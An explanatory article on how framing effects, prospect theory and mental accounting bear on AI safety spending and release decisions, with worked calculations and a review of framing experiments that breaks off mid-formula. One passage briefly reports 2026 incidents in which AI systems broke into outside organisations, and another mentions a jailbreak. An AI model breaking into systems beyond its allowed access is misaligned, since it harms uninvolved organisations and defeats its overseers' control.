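# Framing effects and cognitive biases in decisions about AI safety investment and deployment

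## What a decision about AI safety involves, and what counts as a bias

A framing effect is a change in what people choose when the same options are described in different words. Framing effects are cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Psychologists and economists have studied these errors since the 1970s, mostly by asking volunteers to make choices about money, medicine or public policy. Choices about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) seem likely to attract the same errors, since they involve small or unknown probabilities, large harms, and costs that come well before any benefit. But a firm or a government can also spend little on safety without making an error, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing those decisions from biased ones.

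Safety investment is money, time or computing power spent, or revenue given up, to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. A deployment decision is a choice to release, adopt, restrict, delay or permit such a system. Many decisions are both. For example, a company that postpones a release to do more testing is investing in safety, and it loses sales during the delay.

### Three typical choices

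A developer with a nearly finished model can release it now or hold it back for more testing. OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a related choice later that year when it moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

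Users make smaller decisions many times a day, such as whether to rely on a system's answer without checking it or whether to leave on a safeguard that slows their work. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a benchmark for the first decision, which is to follow whichever answer, the human's or the AI's, has the higher expected score given the information available in each case. People can miss this benchmark by relying on the AI too much or too little. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses the term automation bias for trusting a system completely without checking its output, and notes that users who underestimate a system's accuracy may come to mistrust it.

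A regulator decides for everybody at once. In November 2026 a California state agency proposed that officials be allowed to halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent, or that people may well lose control of the system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the proposal has no force until legislators approve it. The federal government had already gone further in June, when it put export controls on two new Anthropic models and the company shut off access to them. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, traced the controls to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

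In all these choices, caution brings a certain and immediate loss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays", and the essay extract that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* explains that six weeks matter because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A user who checks an answer loses the minute it takes, and a regulator who restricts a model takes it away from paying customers that day. The benefit is avoiding a harm that might not have happened anyway, so nobody can point afterwards to an accident that caution prevented.

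The person who decides may also not be the one who gets hurt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI systems broke into outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and three that Anthropic declined to identify. Those organisations had no say in how much the developers spent on containment. Similarly, when a doctor trusts a faulty diagnostic system, the patient bears most of the harm.

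### Expected value

The usual standard for such choices is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, a month of extra testing costs a developer $30 million and cuts the model's chance of causing $1 billion of damage from 4% to 0.5%. Expected damage falls from $40 million to $5 million. The testing is worth doing because it removes $35 million of expected damage for $30 million, a net gain of $5 million.

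Skipping the testing will rarely look like a bad decision afterwards. A developer that skips it has a 96% chance of keeping its $30 million and seeing nothing go wrong. If it skips testing for ten models in a row, each with the same risk, it still has about a two in three chance of no disaster. If none occurs, its staff will feel they have good evidence that the testing was unnecessary. Some research supports this worry. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes a gap between the choices people make from a written description of the odds and those they make after sampling outcomes themselves. The original explanation was that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience, because a small sample often contains no rare event. Later studies found a gap without rare events too, and its size and even its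 direction vary with the task, so a developer with a clean record does not necessarily underrate the danger.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, a condition called risk. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown or known only as a range. If the chance of damage without testing could lie anywhere from 1% to 8%, and testing would still bring it down to 0.5%, then testing would remove between $5 million and $75 million of expected damage. Testing would cost more than the expected damage it prevents at the low end of that range, but far less at the high end. A developer with a new kind of model is usually in something like this position.

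A bias here means a systematic departure from a standard that the decision maker would accept on reflection, given their own aims and the information they have. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in a predictable direction, which can be toward too much caution or too little. Departing from expected value is not in itself a bias. Someone who pays $40 million to remove $35 million of expected damage may simply want to avoid the risk of ruin, as people who buy insurance do.

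The least controversial standard of this kind is invariance, which means that a preference should not depend on arbitrary features of how the options are described. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) treats it as a basic requirement for forming preferences competently. It appeals to researchers because they can test it without knowing the right answer. They only have to show that people approve spending $30 million on the extra testing under one description and reject it under another that means the same.

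### Kinds of framing

One person might say that a filter screening requests to an AI model "blocks 95%" of harmful requests, and another that it "misses 5%". This is equivalency framing, because the two phrases describe the same outcomes and probabilities. Druckman's example is 95% employment against 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of an issue, so the information also differs. For example, one speaker might say that the filter protects children, and another that it turns away security researchers with honest questions. Both may be right, and a listener who changes their mind after hearing the second speaker has learned something and has not necessarily made a mistake.

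Real arguments about AI mostly use emphasis frames. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus listed a delay to training as a risk to investors weeks before Amodei's essay presented a delay as a matter of safety standards. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication were also emphasis frames. Most findings called framing effects are therefore poor evidence of bias, whatever they show about persuasion.

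Equivalency framing itself comes in several forms. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, proposed the division that most researchers now use:

- **Risky-choice framing** concerns a choice between options that differ in risk. One filter is certain to block 500 of 1,000 harmful requests; another has an even chance of blocking all of them or none. The experimenter describes both in terms of requests blocked, or both in terms of requests missed. People typically favour the sure option in the first wording and the gamble in the second, a pattern best known from a 1981 experiment about a disease.
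- **Attribute framing** concerns the evaluation of one thing. "Blocks 95%" and "misses 5%" belong here, since nobody has to choose between a sure thing and a gamble.
- **Goal framing** concerns messages that urge an action. "If you switch the filter on, you will be protected" competes with "if you leave it off, you will be unprotected".

Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that many goal-framing experiments compare messages with different content, such as jobs gained by keeping a rule and jobs lost by scrapping it, and so end up testing emphasis framing.

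A more basic objection to treating any framing effect as an error is that the choice of words carries information. People tend to describe good performance in positive terms and bad performance in negative terms. An engineer who reports that a filter "misses 5%" may be hinting that she expected better, and a manager who takes the hint is reasoning well. Sahn and colleagues call this the "information leakage" explanation, and Brugman likewise points out that logically equivalent statements can convey different information. This objection weakens the inference from framing effect to bias, though it seems to matter less when the listener knows that the wording was arbitrary.

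Framing that changes people's opinions about a problem does not necessarily change their willingness to spend money on it. Sahn and colleagues gave a representative sample of American adults facts about school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospitals, worded positively or negatively. Negative wording made respondents more worried, angrier and more likely to think the problem deserved government attention. Varying the wording of policies to address these problems did not change support for them. This may not hold for AI, but if it does, saying that a filter "misses 5%" might make it sound more alarming without making anyone more willing to pay for a better one.

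A reference point is the situation against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. For example, a team that planned to launch in November sees a January launch as a loss, while a team that always planned for January sees it as on schedule. Mental accounting means treating money or time differently depending on the category one has put it in. A manager might refuse to pay for a test from the launch budget but readily approve it from an unspent safety budget. Debiasing is a change to training, presentation or procedure that aims to reduce a systematic error. An easy way to try this would be to print "blocks 95% and misses 5%" in every report.

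### Four explanations for low spending

The developer with the $30 million test might release the model without testing it, and biased judgement is one possible reason. The developer may have the right figures but act as though testing lowered the chance of damage by one percentage point instead of three and a half, because none of its earlier models caused such damage. By that estimate, the test removes only $10 million of expected damage.

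Private incentives would lead to the same release even if the developer reasoned correctly. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, the test is worth $7 million to it, however large the benefit to everyone else. Competition adds to the pressure. In a passage reproduced in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei argues that the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and that legislation is the only solution. Liability law directly affects how much of the damage the developer pays for. In October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the law on defective goods, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Such a rule could raise the developer's share above a fifth.

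Or the developer may have different values from its critics. It may think users gain a great deal from having the model a month sooner. If it values that gain at $10 million, the total cost of the delay is $40 million, and delaying is no longer worthwhile. Such disputes often mix values with predictions. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because he sees great benefits in the technology and partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Someone could reject either reason without accusing him of bias.

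The remaining possible explanation is that the developer lacks information. If its best evidence suggests a 1% risk without testing, the test would reduce expected damage by $5 million, and skipping it is a sensible decision even though the 1% estimate is wrong.

The developer values the test at $10 million, $7 million, $35 million or $5 million, and in each case it releases. An outsider who sees only the release, or only a small safety budget, cannot infer the reason. The outsider may not even be able to tell that the budget is small, since that depends on probabilities nobody has measured. Often the facts of the decision aren't public either. Tech Trenches, for example, complains that no one outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date. The explanations can also operate together, as when a company that profits from an early release has little reason to look for evidence against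 it.

The remedy for a poor safety decision depends on its cause. Rewording a risk report will do little to change the decision of a firm that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, and a liability rule will not provide a probability that nobody knows.

Some kinds of study separate the explanations better than others. Researchers can use theory to work out which way a given bias should push a decision, and so what to look for. Experiments with hypothetical choices are better at isolating a cause. If researchers assign people at random to read "blocks" or "misses", the two groups have the same incentives, values and background knowledge on average, so a difference in their choices must come from the wording. The weakness of these experiments is that nobody's money or job is at stake. No published experiment appears to have tested gain and loss wording this way on a decision about an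 AI safety budget, so the evidence has to come from related decisions and other groups of people.

Laboratory games with real payments let the experimenter set the incentives and see whether players take more risk than the payoffs justify. Studies of users and of the public can measure how people respond to actual AI systems and warnings, though a user's habits are weak evidence of how a company's board decides. Records of real decisions have the stakes that experiments lack, but incentives, values, information and judgement all vary at once across them. In trials of debiasing methods, if a new procedure changes what people choose while their incentives and information stay the same, biased judgement becomes a more plausible explanation of their earlier choices.

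## What prospect theory and mental accounting predict about safety spending

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to explain choices that do not fit expected value, such as buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Because the theory is quantitative, anyone who knows what a safety measure costs, what harm it prevents and how likely that harm is can calculate whether a person whose choices fit the theory would pay for it. For some safety decisions, but not all, the calculations support the common summary of the theory that "losses make people gamble".

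*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) presents the later version, cumulative prospect theory, which divides a choice into two stages. The person first forms a picture of the options, including a reference point, and then values each option and picks the one with the highest value. The formulas cover only the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of framing, so a researcher can predict what a developer would do from a given reference point, but not which reference point the developer will use.

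### The two formulas

The value function converts a gain or loss into a subjective value:

$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for losses}$$

Here *x* is the change from the reference point, not the person's total wealth. The exponent 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. A gain of 10 has a value of 7.6, and a gain of 20 has a value of 14.0, less than twice as much. The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion. A loss of 10 has a value of −17.1, so it hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of 10 pleases. These values have no natural unit and only serve to compare options.

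The weighting function converts a stated probability into a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

The constant *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If it were 1, the weight would equal the probability. At these lower values, the function inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
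|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |

If an option has one possible gain or loss and otherwise changes nothing, its value is the value of that outcome times the weight for its probability. If it has several possible losses, the worst one gets the weight for its own probability. Each next-worst loss gets the weight for the chance of losing at least that much, minus the total weight already given to worse losses. Gains work the same way, starting from the best.

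All four constants are medians across 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student compared gambles with lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions, and Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student's choices separately. The largest sum in the main set of gambles was $400, and the stakes were hypothetical, since every student was paid a flat $25. The students mostly avoided risk when they had a high chance of a gain and took risks when they had a high chance of a loss. Both tendencies reversed when the probability was 10% or less, and 22 of the 25 students showed this whole pattern.

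Results from these students may not carry over to the board of an AI company, though some evidence suggests that experience and higher stakes do not remove the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study that found it among experienced oil executives considering large but hypothetical sums. They also describe an experiment in Beijing in which students earned about three times their normal monthly income. On average, those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But that experiment concerned gains, while safety spending is about avoiding losses. A board also spends the company's money and discusses the decision first. Calculations with these constants are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

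### The same cost as a loss and as a saving

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that a large majority of people prefer a sure $800 to an 85% chance of winning $1,000. A large majority also prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. Both choices have the worse expected value. This preference for the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses is called the reflection effect. It is not inconsistent, because winning money and losing money are different outcomes. In a framing effect, such as the one in the disease experiment, the outcomes stay the same and only the reference point changes.

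Suppose a safety measure costs 10, in millions of dollars, and removes a 50% chance of losing 20. The expected loss is also 10, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either choice. A manager who takes the present situation as the reference point sees only losses:

- Paying for safety is a sure loss of 10, with a value of −17.1.
- Going without is a loss of 20, with a value of −31.4, at a weight of 0.454. That comes to −14.3.

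The manager gambles. Now suppose a colleague presents the same decision by saying that the company stands to lose 20, that the measure is certain to save 10 of it, and that going without has an even chance of saving all 20 or nothing. The reference point is now −20, and every outcome is a gain or zero:

- Paying for safety is a sure gain of 10, with a value of 7.6.
- Going without is a gain of 20, with a value of 14.0, at a weight of 0.421. That comes to 5.9.

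The manager pays. Neither choice is a mistake by expected value, but switching between them violates invariance. According to the formulas, the manager would pay at most about 8.2 when the outcomes look like losses and 12.5 when they look like gains. Wording should therefore change the decision only if the price falls between these limits. If the measure cost 5, the manager would buy it under either description.

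The next case has the same cost and the same expected loss, but the harm is rarer and larger. The measure costs 10 and removes a 10% chance of losing 100. The manager pays for it under either framing. If the manager sees the outcomes as losses, paying has a value of −17.1 and going without has a value of −22.0, because the 10% chance is weighted as 17%. If the manager sees them as gains from a reference point of −100, paying is a sure gain of 90, worth 52.4, and going without is a 90% chance of gaining 100, worth 41.0.

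The theory does not predict that describing outcomes as losses always reduces safety spending or always increases it. Here, loss wording lowers the most the manager would pay from about 32 to 13, but the manager still pays because both figures are above the price. In the 50% case, it stops the manager from paying at all. Predicting a real safety budget requires the probability, the price and the reference point, and knowing that someone "used a loss frame" gives neither the probability nor the price.

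### Rare disasters

Many harms that worry AI developers are less than 10% likely. The developer in the earlier example could spend $30 million on a test that cuts the chance of $1 billion of damage from 4% to 0.5%. If the developer sees these outcomes as losses, the formulas give testing a value of −69 and skipping it a value of −95, so the developer tests. It would pay up to about $51 million for the test, which removes only $35 million of expected damage. On these figures, the bias leads to too much spending on safety.

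But the weighting formula fits the students' choices well only between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight probabilities below that range or neglect them altogether. A developer that rounds 4% down to zero sees the test as a $30 million loss that buys nothing. Rounding seems more likely at one in ten thousand than at 4%, but the theory sets no threshold. It is therefore consistent with both overspending on the highest-stakes harms and neglecting them completely.

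*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains AI accidents by people's neglect of rare risks. Lee and colleagues argue that some rare, high-risk events surprise people even in an unchanged environment, because people treat a small probability as zero and misjudge how bad the event would be. But in their introductory example, they say most people would pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10, which suggests that people overweight the risk. Their formal model also assumes that people underweight rare losses, whereas the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study overweighted losses at probabilities of 5% and 10%. The paper's main results are proofs of what follows if people misperceive the world in this way, not evidence that AI developers do.

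Ignoring a tiny probability can also be deliberate. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes attitudes to risk from beliefs and values, and notes that some people leave out very unlikely outcomes because they think these should not count. A developer that adopts this as a policy, and would still defend it after seeing the figures, is not making an error in the sense used here, but one that never noticed it had rounded 4% to zero probably is.

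The weighting function also affects how people value partial safeguards. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, predict that people will pay more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%. With the 1992 constants, the first reduction counts about 1.75 times as much as the second. They also describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowered the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when told it was fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it was effective in half the cases.

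Safeguards for AI rarely remove a risk completely. If the vaccine result carries over, a filter that "stops every request about dangerous pathogens" would attract more money than one that "halves the number of dangerous requests", even if pathogen requests were half of all dangerous requests and the two filters were equally beneficial. It would be hard to say which amount was wrong, since Tversky and Kahneman could not tell whether people overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing it.

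All of this assumes stated probabilities. People tend to prefer bets with known odds to ambiguous ones. But the 1992 article also cites work by Heath and Tversky in which people consistently preferred vague bets in their own area of expertise to matched bets on chance devices. Engineers judging their own model are also working within their expertise, so ambiguity need not make them cautious. The constants come from choices with stated numerical probabilities, so they cannot show which tendency would be stronger.

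### Loss aversion and the decision to launch

The manager who faced a sure safety cost of 10 or a 50% chance of losing 20 gambles because of diminishing sensitivity to losses and because 50% is treated as 45%. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because when every outcome is a loss, the multiplier 2.25 applies to both options and cancels out. Without it, the manager would compare −7.6 with −6.3 and still gamble.

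Loss aversion matters when an option could bring either a gain or a loss. A launch with even odds of gaining 20 or losing 10 has an expected value of +5. Under the theory, the possible gain contributes 5.9 and the possible loss −7.7, for a total of about −1.9. Holding the model back has a value of zero, so the developer holds it back. If gains and losses counted equally, the launch would have a value of about +2.4 and go ahead. The median student was similarly reluctant and would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $202.

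This caution depends on the reference point. If a rival has just launched and gained 20, the developer may compare itself with the rival. Holding back then counts as a loss of 20, with a value of −31.4. Launching leads either to zero, if the developer matches the rival, or to a loss of 30, and has a value of −20.4. Neither option can now produce a gain, so loss aversion multiplies both values by the same factor and no longer favors holding back. The developer launches because that option has the higher value.

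A lower reference point has the same result. Suppose the developer has already written off the 10 it might lose. Holding back then looks like a gain of 10, worth 7.6, and launching looks like an even chance of gaining 30, worth 8.4, so the developer still launches. Of these three reference points, only the one from which launching could bring either a gain or a loss leads to caution. Drawing attention to a possible loss can therefore make a developer more careful, but it can become less careful if it sees every outcome as a loss.

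In this example the launch is a good bet, so caution gives up expected value. Comparison with a rival can also make a bad bet look acceptable. If the possible loss is 25 instead of 10, the expected value of launching falls to −2.5. The developer values the launch at −11.5 relative to its present position and refuses it. If it compares itself with the rival instead, it values launching at −29.1 and holding back at −31.4, so it launches.

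This would be a bias only if the rival's launch left the developer's own prospects unchanged. If the rival is taking its customers, holding back costs money, and a developer that ignored this would be making a mistake. Falling behind in a race usually involves both a real loss and an unflattering comparison, so it is hard to tell from a hurried launch alone whether a reference point influenced the decision.

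### Mental accounts and the safety budget

Prospect theory takes the options as given, but people also have to decide which costs and benefits belong together. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1981 that people do this by setting up psychological accounts. Each account specifies which outcomes to evaluate together and what result counts as neutral. The account is usually minimal and includes only the direct consequences of the choice.

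In their best-known example, they asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 bill. Of these, 88% said they would still buy the ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had bought the ticket in advance and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups were $10 poorer and had to decide whether to pay $10 to see the play. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people charge the second ticket to the same account as the first, so the play seems to cost $20, while the lost bill belongs to no particular account.

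A safety team may face a similar decision when an equipment fault ruins a $10 million evaluation and repeating it would cost another $10 million. If the manager thinks of the evaluation as now costing $20 million, the repeat may look excessive, although the first $10 million is gone either way. If the company had instead lost $10 million on exchange rates, the manager might have approved the evaluation without hesitation.

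The size of the account also affects decisions. In another experiment, 68% of respondents were willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so for a $125 calculator. Similarly, in the value function, a cost of 10 by itself has a value of −17.1, but adding it to 100 already spent lowers the total value by only 11.3. Decision-makers might therefore approve a test more readily as a small item in a very large training budget than as a separate expense, and the saving from cutting it would also look small.

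Mental accounts also affect whether a payment feels like a loss. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which more people chose a sure loss over a larger probable loss when the experimenters called the sure loss an "insurance premium". Kahneman and Tversky later described this as the difference between a cost, which buys something, and an uncompensated loss. A finance director might accept $10 million a year described as a premium for releasing models safely, but resist the same sum described as money lost to delays.

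Judging each choice separately, which economists call narrow bracketing, can lead people to pick a combination they would reject if they saw it whole. In the 1981 article, respondents made two decisions at the same time. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. 73% of respondents chose the worse pair and 3% the better one. When another group saw the combined options, all 86 people chose the better one. In a version with smaller, real payoffs, 60% still chose the worse pair.

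Narrow bracketing can make a developer too cautious. A single launch with even odds of gaining 20 or losing 10 has a value of −1.9, as calculated above. Two such independent launches considered together have a value of about +0.4, so the developer would accept the pair but refuse each launch separately. For rare harms, narrow bracketing may instead make the developer too careless. Someone might ignore a 4% chance of disaster from one model but not the one-in-three chance over ten such models.

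A separate safety budget formalizes a mental account. Suppose a company sets aside $40 million for safety in January, and in November the product team overspends. If the product budget funds safety tests, a $10 million test adds to the overspending and is an obvious cut. If the money is in its own account, the company already regards it as spent, so using it does not feel like a loss. The separate budget protects safety spending when the product side is under pressure, as long as managers cannot easily move money out.

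The same budget becomes a cap when safety needs turn out to be greater than expected. Suppose only $10 million remains in December when the team proposes a $30 million test that would reduce expected damage by $35 million. The company has enough unspent marketing money to cover the difference, but the manager refuses because the test exceeds what is left in the safety budget. Managers may also treat the original $40 million as the right amount, even if little thought went into setting it in January, and so see any request above it as an overrun.

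Keeping separate budgets can be rational. Tversky and Kahneman compare precommitment to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and a company that expects to be tempted to spend money elsewhere in November has a good reason to commit it in January. The company errs if it refuses a transfer that it would have approved after considering both budgets together. Even then, incentives may explain the refusal. A marketing director whose bonus depends on the marketing budget will defend it even without any confusion about what money is worth.

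### Low spending without bias

Economists can explain limited safety spending without these biases. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) modelled how much a firm should spend to protect its information when spending lowers the risk of a breach. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formula for the cost of AI accidents that is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. Accident costs fall as a power of the amount invested, so each further unit of investment prevents less damage than the last.

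A firm that calculates correctly will stop testing before it has removed the risk. In an invented example, *n* rounds of testing leave expected damage of 100/*n*, and each round costs 1. Ten rounds cost 10 and leave damage of 10, for a total of 20. Twenty rounds would halve the remaining damage but raise the total to 25, so the firm stops at ten. If it had to pay for only a fifth of the damage, it would stop at four or five rounds and leave expected damage of at least 20, without any change in wording or reference point.

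Tsoy applies this kind of reasoning to an AI supply chain. An upstream provider trains a large language model, and competing downstream firms pay to use it. For example, several travel agencies might use the model to answer customers, and it might give one of them bad legal advice about a cancellation. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds any safety training it wants, and decides how much to produce. In Tsoy's main version, only the downstream firms pay for accidents, but the provider gains from safety because a safer model brings a higher fee.

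The provider may underinvest because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. With subscription fees, a provider with half the bargaining power receives half of what each firm gains from using the model, but it pays for all of the upstream training. How much this reduces investment depends on how well general training carries over to the firms' particular uses. Under one plausible setting, where 100 units of the provider's safety data are as effective as 10 units of a firm's own, the provider's safety training is, by the formulas, a quarter of the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

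If the provider underinvests in safety, downstream firms that add their own training make up the shortfall, though at a higher total cost. If they add none, the final product is less safe. Competition among downstream firms raises their investment, because a safer model lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. These firms therefore generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's result shows that the provider *may* underinvest, not that the market always supplies too little safety.

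Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show how much a provider would spend to prevent a disaster. It covers lower-impact errors, whose frequency falls predictably as developers add safety data. Its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers.

Incentives can still outweigh framing when the harm is large. The manager who faced a 10% chance of losing 100 paid 10 for safety under both descriptions. If the company has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the manager faces a 10% chance of losing 20. When the outcomes are described as losses, paying for safety has a value of −17.1 and not paying has a value of −5.3. When they are described as gains from a reference point of −20, the values are 7.6 for paying and 9.9 for not paying. The manager now refuses to pay under both descriptions, as would someone who compared the cost of 10 with the company's expected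 loss of 2.

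## Framing experiments with software developers

Researchers can use the formulas of prospect theory to work out when wording might change a decision about safety, but they need experiments to find out whether it does. Very few experiments have tested this on software developers. The two clearest adapt a problem about a disease that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, and researchers still disagree about what the answers to that problem mean.

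### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A.

Another 155 students read the same story with the results given as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78% of the students chose D. If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treated A and C as equivalent, and B and D likewise. On that assumption, the change of wording raised the share who chose the gamble from 28% to 78%.

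Every programme saves 200 people on average, so only changing one's choice when the wording changes violates invariance. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, which suggests that education and professional experience don't reliably prevent it.

Later studies confirmed the effect but usually found a smaller one. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which combined more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants, put it at *d* = 0.31, where *d* is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Steiger and Kühberger updated the analysis in 2018, allowing for journals' preference for positive results, and got 0.52. In the 2014 Many Labs project, a group of laboratories repeated the experiment, counted every result, and found an effect of 0.60. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of about the same size among more than 100,000 people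 in 49 countries. An effect of 0.60 roughly corresponds to 36% of people gambling under one wording and 64% under the other.

### What "200 people will be saved" means

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the two descriptions may not be equivalent, because people often use a number to mean a minimum. Someone who says a job needs three people usually means at least three. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, then Program A saves at least as many people as B on average, and possibly more. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, then more people may die under C than under D on average. Anyone who reads both numbers this way can choose A in one version and D in the other without contradicting themselves.

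Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After participants chose, he asked how they had understood the number in the sure option, and 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". In another version, Mandel stated both outcomes of the sure option: 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. Only 24% then read the number as "at least", and the wording no longer affected choices.

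The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Participants were asked what the number meant only after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. Also, fewer than a third of participants read the number as exact, so Mandel could easily have missed a moderate framing effect among them.

Adding the word "exactly" is a more direct test, which Mandel ran in a separate experiment with about 38 people in each group. Under the original wording, 58% chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (writing as Joe and Leif, 2013) pointed out in *Exactly* that a reduction of this size in the framing effect could easily be chance. They repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the extra word.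 A colleague had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Over two of those years, 63% of his students chose to save 200 people for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication and posted a longer reply on his website.

In Walch's German-language experiments, the framing effect also persisted with the equivalent of "exactly", but it reversed with the equivalent of "at most". The reversal makes sense because saving at most 200 people sounds worse than saving 200, and losing at most 400 sounds better than losing 400. People clearly pay attention to whether a number is a minimum or a maximum, but misreading the numbers does not seem to be the main cause of the framing effect.

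The largest recent test of Mandel's other change, spelling out both halves of an option, is DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. In it, 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Under the standard descriptions, people gambled in 23.8% of choices with gain wording and 47.5% with loss wording. When both options were described with their good and bad results in full, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Earlier studies had typically found no framing effect with complete descriptions, but DeKay notes that they were small, usually with fewer than 100 people reading such descriptions.

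Complete descriptions cut the framing effect from about 24 percentage points to 10. They remove doubt about the number and also show every reader both the good and bad outcomes. Adding the word "exactly" only removes the doubt, and a large effect remained in the biggest English-language tests of that wording. This suggests that most of the reduction comes from seeing both outcomes. If so, Mandel's objection justifies fewer people's choices than it might seem to, because someone who would change their mind when reminded that the other 400 people die could have worked that out from the original wording.

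### Open-source developers and a late project

Graf-Vlachy (2023), in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, replaced the disease with a software project. He asked developers to imagine that they had just found some incorrectly implemented requirements and would miss a deadline by six weeks. They could cut non-essential features or simplify the software's architecture. Graf-Vlachy assigned each developer at random to one of two descriptions:

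| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cut non-essential features | "you will recover 2 weeks" | "you will finish with a delay of 4 weeks" |
| Simplify the architecture | 1/3 chance of recovering all 6 weeks; 2/3 chance of performance problems and recovering no time | 1/3 chance of no delay; 2/3 chance of performance problems and a 6-week delay |
| Developers who chose to simplify | 7 of 63 (11.1%) | 19 of 61 (31.1%) |

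Loss wording nearly tripled the share of developers who took the gamble. If wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about six times in a thousand (*p* = 0.006). The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference:

$$0.311 - 0.111 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.311 \times 0.689}{61} + \frac{0.111 \times 0.889}{63}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.14$$

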